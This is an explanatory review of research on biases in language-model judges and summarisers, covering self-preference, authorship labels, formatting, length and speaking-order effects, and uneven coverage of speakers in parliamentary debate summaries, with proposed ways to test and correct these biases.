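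To compare the effects of style and belief, the researchers swapped the reasons attached to the two answers. The three stronger judges were more likely to choose the rival's correct answer when it came with a reason they had written. The two weaker judges became less accurate. Style therefore still influenced the stronger judges, even when it supported an answer they had originally rejected.

### Medical answers without names

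*The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested whether judges need to see names in order to favour an answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The judges saw no names and were told not to try to identify who wrote each answer.

The study's main measure holds the answer fixed and changes the judge:

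answer rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, the bias is 2 positions. Both rankings are of the same answer, so its quality cancels out, as in the column comparisons of family preference.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The bias was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra. It was smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. The average was about the same (1.26) when judges ranked the answers without the study's five scoring criteria.

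The average slightly overstates how far judges move their own answers because, as with the column scores, an outside judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. If all eight judges moved their own answers up by the same amount, a measured bias of 1.22 would mean that each judge moved its answer about 1.07 positions.

The measure also limits how much bias a strong model can show. Outside judges already put Claude Opus 5's answers in about second place on average, so its measured bias could hardly exceed one position. Its score of 0.97 is close to that maximum, so it does not show that Claude Opus 5 is less partial than GPT-5.6 Sol.

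The researchers then repeated the rankings for 200 questions with the author's name on every answer. The average bias was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, so hiding the names had not reduced it. Visible names may have led judges to rely on the same reputations, which would bring their rankings closer together, but the study did not test this.

The same models also judged simulated consultations in which they had played the doctor and another model the patient. These consultations are closer to a debate transcript because the judge reads several turns. The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, and did not clearly depend on the number of turns.

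The judges were not told who wrote each answer, so stated names cannot explain these results. But a judge could have recognised the author, preferred familiar text or agreed with what the answer said. For example, two models may disagree about which treatment is best, and each may prefer the answer that recommends its own choice. The study did not yet have physicians' ratings, so it cannot show whether a judge was wrong to favour its own answer.

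### What a stated name changes

Being told who wrote an argument can still affect a judge's verdict. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 controversial topics. All four then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements, once with no source given and nine times with different sources, such as "a person from China" or a particular model. This gave 192,000 assessments.

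When statements were shown without a source, the judges' average agreement with them was above 90% for every combination of judge and author. All four models therefore broadly endorsed most of what the others wrote. This average measures how strongly the models agreed with the statements, not how often they agreed with one another. Two judges could both average 95% and still give their lowest ratings to different statements.

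All four judges gave lower ratings when the prompt named "a person from China" as the source. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 points across all topics and 24.4 points on politics and international relations. Grok 2's ratings on those topics fell by 14.2 points.

The drop seems to depend on whether a statement fits the views associated with its supposed author. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when the author was described as "a person", but 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". The reason in its output was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as "a person from the USA". The ratings showed no visible bias against Chinese authors on environmental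 topics.

The same study found little evidence that judges favour text because they are told they wrote it. Three of the four judges gave lower ratings on average when told that they had written a statement, while o3-mini gave slightly higher ones. However, most ratings were already near 95%, so they had much more room to fall than to rise.

Chae and colleagues found the opposite when they added labels to the story elements from their earlier test. They paired a judge's own selection with one from another model that the judge had scored about equally without labels. They then labelled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true.

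All ten judges gave selections higher scores when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's. The average difference was 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and the real author made no significant difference. Compared with scores given without labels, six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was clear, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, but the drop was smaller for selections labelled as its own.

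The effect also appeared with 90 research proposals, but it depended on the criterion. Proposals labelled as the judge's own scored 0.24 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale but 0.12 points lower for feasibility.

Chae and colleagues argue that their results count against familiarity as an explanation, because each model has characteristic choices but showed no clear preference for them without labels. The results are weak evidence about prose or speeches, though. The selections were ready-made sentences in random order, so a judge's own selection may have been no easier for it to predict word by word.

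Newer models also react to labels, but not consistently in their own favour. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested three judges on four texts that Popov had written without AI, changing only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Claude.md". On average, a label from the judge's own family changed the score by at most 0.1 points out of ten compared with a rival's label. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an economics exam answer 0.75 points more with a Claude label than with a rival's, and a passage from a book 0.56 points less. These opposing effects nearly cancelled out in the average, so a label can change individual verdicts even when the judge shows almost no overall bias.

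Asking a judge to reason step by step does not necessarily reduce the influence of authorship labels. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five judges two summaries by the same model but labelled them as coming from different kinds of system. With an ordinary prompt, the labels shifted the judges' probabilities by 29 to 51 percentage points towards the verdict the labels favoured. One step-by-step reasoning prompt increased the shift for every judge, to as much as 71 points.

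### Names inside a debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied identity labels in debates where five copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. Because the debaters were copies, neither style nor familiarity could systematically distinguish a debater's own answer from a peer's, but the prompts labelled each answer as one or the other.

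When answers were labelled to show which was its own and which was its peer's, and the two differed, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer on medical questions 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without the labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. The labels made the model defer to its peer more often, which is the opposite of self-preference. Labels increased deference in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets.

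Removing the labels also made Qwen2.5-32B abandon a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often on the medical questions, while it corrected its own mistakes only 15% less often. Labels can therefore change the debate itself, and hiding names from the judge afterwards cannot undo that change. Because these models were participants, the results do not show how an outside judge would react to names.

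### Blinding a debate transcript

A judge needs to know which speeches belong to the same debater, so a blind transcript should use neutral labels such as "Debater A" and "Debater B". The researcher also has to remove identifying details from filenames and speeches, since a debater may mention its developer or say that it is a language model. In parliamentary debates, a speaker's constituency or party may be clear from the argument, and removing those clues could change what the speech means.

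The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends running an evaluation both with and without the source. Adding a third version with the names swapped would show whether the verdicts change with the names. Suppose that in the debates about banning cars, the X judge gives the X debater 60% of wins without names, 66% with the true names and 54% with the names swapped. The names then shift the result by about 6 points in either direction, and blinding removes that effect. If the Y judge gives the same debater 50% of wins without names, the judges still differ by 10 points for reasons other than the names.

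Rewriting both sides' speeches might reduce that remaining difference if it comes from style or familiarity. A model from a third family could do this, although its wording might be more familiar to one judge than to the other. Rewriting is also riskier in a debate than in a short answer, because it can alter quotations that the judge is supposed to check and it changes the phrasing that makes one debater more persuasive than another. It also cannot remove the effect of shared belief, because a judge that already agrees with a ban on cars will still find that position in the rewritten speeches.

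## How do length, formatting and speaking order sway different judges?

A judge that isn't biased toward its own model may still be biased toward speeches with bullet points, longer speeches or the side that spoke last. Replacing one judge with another changes who benefits only if their biases differ. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges on pairs of single answers, not debates, and found large differences between them. Soumik tried nine ways of running a judge, from a plain prompt to combinations of corrections.

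### Formatting

Soumik gave the judges two versions of the same answer to each of 50 questions, one in plain paragraphs and one in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

style bias = share of verdicts for the formatted version − share of verdicts for the plain version

A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the judge always picked the formatted version. Soumik scored length the same way, as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The table shows the results with a plain prompt. The last column covers 30 of the formatting pairs, which two people also read.

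| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Picked the formatted version (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |

Suppose the two debaters in the debate about banning cars make equally good arguments, but the X debater uses bullet points and the Y debater writes in paragraphs. If a tie counts as half a win, a judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro's style bias would give the X debater 88% of the wins, and a judge with GPT-4o's bias would give it 55%.

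Four of the judges preferred formatted text much more strongly than the two human readers did. The readers, Soumik and a volunteer, picked the formatted version 57% of the time and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs. Two readers are too few to show what people in general prefer, and a preference for formatting would be reasonable if it makes text easier to read.

The bias also depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always picked the formatted version of a mathematics answer. In creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o leaned towards plain text (−0.45). Each of these figures comes from only 20 verdicts. A debate speech is closer to an essay than to a mathematical solution, so the averages in the table may overstate how much formatting matters in a debate.

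### Length

For the length test, a model expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer versions, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Claude's score of −0.12 reflects a margin of six verdicts across only 50 pairs, which could easily be chance. The gap between Claude and the judges that scored 0.40 or more is much less likely to be chance.

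All five judges preferred the longer answer when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, every judge picked the complete version at least 88% of the time.

In ordinary texts, length and content are harder to separate. For *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. They then made the models revise their summaries to fit a word limit, and the figure fell to 57%. Length probably explains most of that drop, but the revisions may also have changed what the summaries covered.

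People favour longer answers too, so a judge with no length preference would not necessarily match them. In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people and models compared spoken answers from conversations with voice assistants. People picked the longer answer 12.9 percentage points more often than the shorter one, compared with 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and only 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Gemini strongly favoured the padded answers in Soumik's test, so a length bias measured on one kind of answer is a poor basis for correcting a judge's scores on another.

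### Which corrections raise agreement with people?

Soumik also ran the judges on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark that includes human preferences. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people, counting ties as a third possible verdict. In the "both orders" column, the judge read each pair once in each order, and a reversed verdict became a tie. The combined method did the same but also had the judge reason step by step and score five criteria.

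| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined method clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and probably Llama. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Claude looks like the worst of the five judges with a plain prompt, eight points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but is four points ahead of that model with the combined method. Scoring the five criteria without the other corrections changed agreement by at most about two points.

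Some of these gains may come from judges declaring more ties. People called 24% of the pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined method. Its extra ties could match people's verdicts even if its judgement of quality had not improved. Extra ties cannot explain Claude's gain, because Claude declared fewer with the combined method (12%) than with the plain prompt (24%).

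Higher agreement with people did not always come with less bias. The combined method raised Claude's style bias slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.28. If people also like longer answers, a judge can agree with them more often while becoming more sensitive to length. Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias most consistently, to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude. No correction reduced length bias in all the judges.

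### Prompt position, labels and the last word

A debate judge may react to the order in which the prompt lists the two sides, to their labels, or to who spoke last. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, used written debates from debate.org to separate these effects. Their judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but the method still works for newer models.

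The researchers assembled 1,300 debates in which Pro and Con spoke last equally often. Each side had won the audience vote in half the debates it closed and half those it opened. In the original debates, Con spoke last about 78% of the time, and always naming the last speaker as the winner would have matched the audience vote 68% of the time. A judge that favours the last speaker can therefore look accurate on unbalanced data.

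Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favoured the side listed second in the prompt's final question. They kept each side's label fixed and changed only the order of the labels in that question. Always listing Pro first, instead of using a random order, moved 54 of GPT-4's verdicts from Pro to Con and 6 from Con to Pro. For GPT-3.5, the numbers were 86 and 25.

To test the effect of labels, the researchers randomised the listing order and swapped the names of the two sides. When the sides were labelled "1" and "−1", GPT-3.5 changed its verdict in 589 debates, and in 556 of them it sided with whoever was "−1". GPT-4 did the same in 166 of 177 changed verdicts. Both models also favoured "B" over "A", though less strongly.

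GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both tended to favour the side that spoke last. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 gave Pro 61% of wins when Pro spoke last and 33% when Con did, while GPT-4 gave Pro 55% and 45%. The true effect may be larger if the audience also favoured the last speaker. A side that won the audience vote without the last word would then have argued especially well, so an unbiased judge would tend to favour the side that spoke first in this balanced set.

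After the researchers randomised both labels and positions, GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro and GPT-4 towards Con. Replacing one judge with the other could therefore change which side has the advantage, even with a balanced prompt.

Newer judges also differ widely in how much order affects them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 judge set-ups on legal cases that had divided real appeal judges. Two models each argued for one party without seeing the other's text, so the arguments could appear in either order. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the result in 11% of trials for the least affected judge and 58% for the most affected. Eight judges significantly favoured one position in the order.

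How much a stronger advocate gained also depended on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% of cases with one judge and in just over 90% with another. A small advantage may mean that the judge resists rhetoric and decides on the merits, but Suttle and Lillis point out that it may also mean the judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones and decides by position or at random.

### People judging debates

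People are susceptible to these effects too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, Brown University, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate between models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit biases in human judgement. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

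The study tested four kinds of slanted rhetoric, including longer speeches. The rhetoric shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for all four kinds were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant alone.

The researchers had first shown the debates to six model judges. They kept a slanted debate only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. The models' shifts in the final set therefore don't show how often such rhetoric sways a model, because the selection guaranteed that it swayed at least one. The selection may also have inflated the human result of 8.6 points, since slanted speeches that moved no model might sway people less.

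People were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without slanted rhetoric, the gap was larger, at 75% and 32%. The study used only four stories, and the correct side spoke first in every debate about two of them and second in every debate about the other two. The gap could therefore reflect a strong preference for the first speaker, the opposite of what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed, or it could arise because the two stories where the correct side spoke first were easier to solve.

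The model judges give a rough check on this. On the four debates without slanted rhetoric, their verdicts were right 5 times out of 12 when the correct side spoke first and 8 times out of 12 when it spoke second. If two of the stories had just been easier, the models would probably have done better on the same ones as people did. But 24 verdicts on four debates are too few to establish that people and models have opposite order biases. Running each story again with the speaking order reversed would be a much better test.

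### An order-swap test

Showing a judge two different texts in both orders is a better test for order bias than showing it two identical texts. When Soumik used identical texts, no judge's preference for either position exceeded 0.04. But a judge can easily call identical texts a tie and still rely on order when the texts differ and the choice is difficult.

Suppose the X and Y debaters write 100 pairs of opening speeches about banning cars, without seeing each other's text. Two judges read every pair twice, once with each speech first, and must name a winner each time. The results below are invented.

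| Verdicts over the two readings | X judge | Y judge |
|---|---|---|
| X speech both times | 40 | 60 |
| Y speech both times | 20 | 30 |
| Whichever speech came first | 30 | 5 |
| Whichever speech came second | 10 | 5 |

The X judge reverses its verdict in 40% of pairs and the Y judge in 10%. Both rates are plausible for real judges. The steadiest judge that Suttle and Lillis tested changed its result in 11% of trials, and Zarei and colleagues found rates from 24% to 53% when judges had to pick a summary. The X judge also favours the first speech, which it chose in 30 of its 40 reversals. The X debater's win rate depends on how the researcher handles these reversals.

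| Way of counting | X judge | Y judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the readings with the X speech first | 70% | 65% |
| Only the readings with the Y speech first | 50% | 65% |
| Both readings, with reversed verdicts as ties worth half a win | 60% | 65% |
| Both readings, without the reversed pairs | 67% | 67% |

The X judge would appear five points more favorable to the X speech than the Y judge if that speech always went first, and 15 points less favorable if it always went second. Both differences result from the X judge's preference for the first speech, so neither is evidence about whether it favors a related model.

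Counting a verdict as a tie when it reverses with the speaking order balances the effect of position but discards information. The X judge never rated two speeches as equal, yet the results now contain 40 ties and no longer show that it usually picked the first speech. The ties pull its result towards 50%, which accounts for the whole remaining gap between the judges. In the pairs where each judge was consistent, both chose the X debater twice as often as the Y debater.

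Leaving out the reversed pairs removes that gap but also 40% of the X judge's data, and the remaining pairs may be the ones with the clearest winners. Researchers cannot easily predict which pairs will drop out, because Zarei and colleagues found that reversed pairs were hardly more alike in wording or structure than the others. Reporting all four counts is therefore best.

Recording a tie whenever a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers can also hide correct verdicts. Soumik tested the judges on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Applying this rule lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3%. The drop doesn't show that the judges got worse at comparing answers, because LLMBar has no ties, so every tie counts as an error, and the rule can turn a correct verdict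 into a tie but never a wrong verdict into a correct one. Giving half credit for reversed verdicts would avoid this penalty, because the result would then be the average accuracy over the two orders.

Some reversals are also due to chance. A researcher can estimate how many by having the judge read each pair twice in the same order. If the X judge changes its verdict in 10 of 100 pairs when the order stays the same, only about 30 of its 40 reversals need another explanation.

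In the summary comparisons, letting the judge declare a tie often made verdicts less consistent. The share of pairs in which the verdicts in the two orders disagreed rose in six of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs in one layout, yet its disagreement rate there rose from 53% to 70%. Disagreement fell sharply when the judges could declare ties and also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them on one criterion at a time. But they then chose the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, mostly because they called so many pairs equal.

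A judge's order bias depends partly on the prompt, so the test needs repeating whenever the prompt changes. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both readings for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came after the summaries, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

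A debate with rebuttals is harder to test, because a reply makes little sense before the speech it answers. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* shuffled the arguments of each debate but kept the record of which arguments attacked or supported which, and Llama 3 70B generally became worse at ranking them by strength. Swapping whole speeches could therefore change how well a judge follows the debate as well as which side it favours. A researcher can still swap the labels and their order in the final question without changing the transcript. Measuring the advantage of speaking last requires new debates on the same motion in which the other side opens. The debaters will then make different speeches, so the comparison needs many debates rather than a single pair.

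## What do models leave out when they summarise a debate?

A summary can shape what a reader concludes about a debate even if it doesn't name a winner. Suppose twenty residents speak about a ban on private cars, and a model condenses their speeches into one page. The summary might omit a shopkeeper who opposed the ban, or misrepresent the shopkeeper as a supporter. A reader with a list of the speakers could notice the omission, but would have to check the transcript to find the misrepresentation.

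Cunningham and colleagues measured both failures in their 50 European Parliament debates, which contain 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. The debates date from 2005 and 2006 because the Parliament later stopped translating its transcripts. The study used five models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small models with downloadable weights, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B. Each model summarised every debate in four ways from the original multilingual transcript and in the same four ways from the official English translation, which gave 2,000 summaries in total.

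### Scoring a summary speaker by speaker

Researchers usually score a summary by comparing the whole summary with the whole source. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that the two texts share, and BERTScore uses a language model to match words by meaning. Cunningham and colleagues show the weakness of both with an invented debate about office spending. John strongly supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. A summary that swaps John's and Paul's opinions still contains nearly all the right words.

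Their own method checks what a reader could learn about each speaker:

1. A model summarises the debate.
2. A second model, Qwen3-30B, reads only the summary and reconstructs one speaker's contribution: the issue, the position, the arguments and any proposals. If the summary says nothing about the speaker, the reconstruction is empty.
3. BERTScore compares the reconstruction with that speaker's original speech.
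4. The researchers repeat this for every speech, so that each one has its own score.

The table shows how the scores treat four summaries of the office debate.

| Summary | ROUGE-2, whole text | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
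| Faithful, but in different words | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both whole-text scores rank the accurate paraphrase last, below a summary that reverses two people's opinions. The speaker-by-speaker score ranks it above the two faulty summaries, but only by about 0.05, and far below the faithful summary that keeps the original wording. A model that paraphrases heavily may therefore score lower than an equally accurate one that stays close to the speakers' words. Comparing speakers within one model's summaries gives better evidence than comparing models.

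The method also depends on the model that does the reconstructing. Cunningham and colleagues had four models reconstruct the same 147 speeches from seven summaries and compared the resulting scores. The correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, so a speaker who scored badly with one model usually scored badly with the others. The correlations would not reveal a mistake that all four models share. However, three experts examined Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and rated them accurate 96% of the time, which makes a large shared mistake unlikely.

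### Who spoke when

Cunningham and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts a speaker's score from their place in the debate. Its published coefficients give the following predictions for summaries that a model wrote from a single prompt.

| Summarising model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
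| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many speakers in the middle. Speaking order affected GPT-5 the least, though its score still fell by about a fifth from the first speaker to the last. If the car debate opened with the ban's sponsors and closed with its critics, Claude Sonnet 4's summary would probably make the ban look more popular than Phi-4's would.

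Unequal coverage can be justified, because some speeches matter more than others. For example, the member who drafted the report under discussion often speaks first, and a good summary should probably give that speech more space. In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue that many apparent order effects come from such differences in importance, or from crude methods of matching a summary to its source. They joined pairs of news articles or short dialogues and had five older models summarise each pair in both orders. Order still had a modest effect. Mistral 7B drew on an average of 4.6 sentences from a news article when it came first and 5.4 when it came second. The models mostly drew on the same parts of each text in either order.

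Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 read the same parliamentary debates and favoured opposite ends of them, so the importance of the speeches cannot fully explain the results. It could still explain part of the effect in any one model. Shuffling the speeches before summarising them would help to separate the effect of importance from that of position, although some speeches would then reply to arguments that had not yet appeared. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) tested mostly small models on 2,773 meetings and conversations and found stronger order effects in the shorter ones, which suggests that the length of a transcript is not the only cause.

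Cunningham and colleagues added an instruction to give all speakers equal attention, but it did not significantly change the order effect in any of the five models. It also made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall, lowering the first speaker's predicted score from 0.50 to 0.32.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found a similar side effect in news summaries. They gave models articles on the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Instructions to be fair made the summaries more politically balanced for some models and less balanced for others, but in all three model families the summaries mentioned fewer of the people, places and organisations in the articles.

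### Parties and languages

After adjusting for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues found that the Claude models represented left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties. Phi-4 did the same, but only when it summarised in stages, because its ordinary summaries left out too many speakers to reveal differences between parties.

The researchers split BERTScore into recall and precision to find out whether the summaries omitted or misrepresented what the other parties' members had said. Recall is the share of the original speech that the reconstruction covers, so omission lowers it. Precision is the share of the reconstruction that the speech supports, so misrepresentation lowers it. The gap between parties was mainly in recall, which means the summaries left out more of what the other parties' members had said but did not clearly distort it more.

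The evidence on distortion is weaker than the evidence on omission, because speakers missing from a summary received a precision of 1. This choice is defensible, since the summary contains nothing false about them, but it makes a party look accurately represented even if a model often drops its members. Calculating precision only for speakers who appear in the summary would be a better test of distortion.

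The regression also did not control for the length or clarity of speeches. If left-of-centre members' speeches were easier to condense, any summariser might cover them more fully. Comparing models on the same speeches could partly settle this, as it does for judges, because a party gap that appears with only some models must come at least partly from the models. A gap that appears with every model could still come from the speeches.

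The models also gave worse coverage to speakers whose language had less text available for training. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a proxy for the amount of training text. The effect was smaller than that of speaking order and was clearest in the Claude models, because Phi-4 and Gemma 3 covered speakers in the middle of a debate so poorly that no language difference was visible there.

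The researchers had expected the penalty to disappear when the models worked from official English translations, but it remained. They suggest that the translations had already lost some of the meaning, because the Parliament often translated through an intermediate language. The scoring may also be at fault. BERTScore always compared the reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and the model behind it may match meanings less well in Estonian than in French. That would lower the scores of Estonian speakers even if the summary were perfect. Having bilingual readers score a sample of speeches would show how much of the penalty comes from the scoring.

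We can learn little about tone from these scores. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four older models summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews. Another model then labelled each interview and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 22% to 26% of cases. Complete reversals were rare, at under 1%. The most common changes were from negative to neutral and from neutral to negative. In a debate summary, a shift from negative to neutral could make a speaker who condemned a proposal seem merely to have reservations.

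### When the opposition disappears

Omissions do the most harm when they remove one side's arguments more than the other's. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, measured this by turning a debate into a graph. The nodes are the arguments and the provisions of the proposal under debate, and the links show which arguments support or attack a provision or another argument. Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, which supporting arguments raise towards 1 and attacking arguments lower towards 0. Each argument starts at 0.2.

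The calculation first combines the supporters, so that each extra one adds a little less than the last. Three supporters of strength 0.2 have a combined strength of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. It combines the attackers in the same way. If support is greater than attack, then:

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (combined support − combined attack)

Suppose three arguments support the car ban and three attack it, each with a strength of 0.2. Support and attack cancel out, and the ban's strength is 0.5. If a summary keeps all three supporting arguments but only one attack, the ban's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2) = 0.64. The summary can therefore make a contested proposal look fairly popular even if every sentence in it is true.

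In a debate on globalisation and the internal market, one provision called for the EU's Better Regulation programme to continue. Its strength was 0.47 in the transcript, 0.54 in Claude Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in the summary by Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Haiku's summary contained three supporting arguments and one attack, while Sonnet's contained five supporting arguments and six attacks. Across seven provisions from this debate, strengths ranged from 0.47 to 0.60 in the transcript. All seven were at least 0.82 in Haiku's summary, and four were at least 0.78 in Sonnet's. Both summaries had the same BERTScore, 0.84, despite these differences.

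These figures are somewhat uncertain. Haiku also built the graphs, and its labels for the links matched those of human experts only 68% of the time. For example, it labelled a speaker's statistics about global inequality as an attack on the Better Regulation provision, though they have little to do with it. Arguments in a summary could also support one another in a circle, which might raise their strengths, while arguments in a transcript could support only earlier ones. This could exaggerate the gap between transcript and summary. It is less likely to explain the gap between Sonnet and Haiku, because the researchers treated both models' summaries alike. They report full results for only two debates, so the size of the problem in other debates is unknown.

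### Summarising in stages

As a remedy, Cunningham and colleagues propose having the model fill in a template for each speech before it writes the summary. In the simpler version, the model merges the templates directly. In the longer version, it first writes four intermediate summaries, one each for all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and then merges those. The table gives the predicted scores for the first, middle and last speaker, calculated as before.

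| Summarising model | Templates merged directly | Templates merged by theme first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

The longer version reduced the order effect in all five models, as Cunningham and colleagues conclude. The simpler version made little difference to the Claude models and greatly increased the advantage that Phi-4 and Gemma 3 gave to late speakers. Perhaps these small models relied mainly on the end of the list of templates, as they had with the transcript.

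Coverage became more even partly because the first speaker was represented less well. In Claude Sonnet 4's summaries, the middle speaker's predicted score rose from 0.17 to 0.26, but the first speaker's fell from 0.46 to 0.38. With Haiku, the first speaker lost more than the middle speaker gained. Gemma 3 ended up treating speakers almost equally, but mostly by representing all of them badly. GPT-5 did better with a single prompt than any other model did with the staged version, although differences in wording may explain part of its lead. Staging did little for speakers of less-resourced languages and did not remove the party gap.

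A related technique has the model count how often each opinion occurs before it writes the summary. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can help larger models cover minority opinions better, but it is less reliable with smaller models, which may struggle with the counting. Researchers should therefore test a staged method on the model they intend to use.

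### A gap in every model

Switching to a different model does not help if it leaves out the same things. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on written opinions about ten questions on topics such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance. For each question, 300 people in the United States gave their views without replying to one another, so the material is closer to a public consultation than to a debate.

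To score the summaries, the researchers collected ratings from 4,500 other people, each of whom had written an opinion and then judged how well a summary reflected it. They trained a small model on 3,600 of these sets of ratings and tested it on the other 900. The model gave each opinion a score from 0 to 1 for how well the summary represented it. It agreed with people better than general-purpose judges did, but the correlation was only moderate, at about 0.48.

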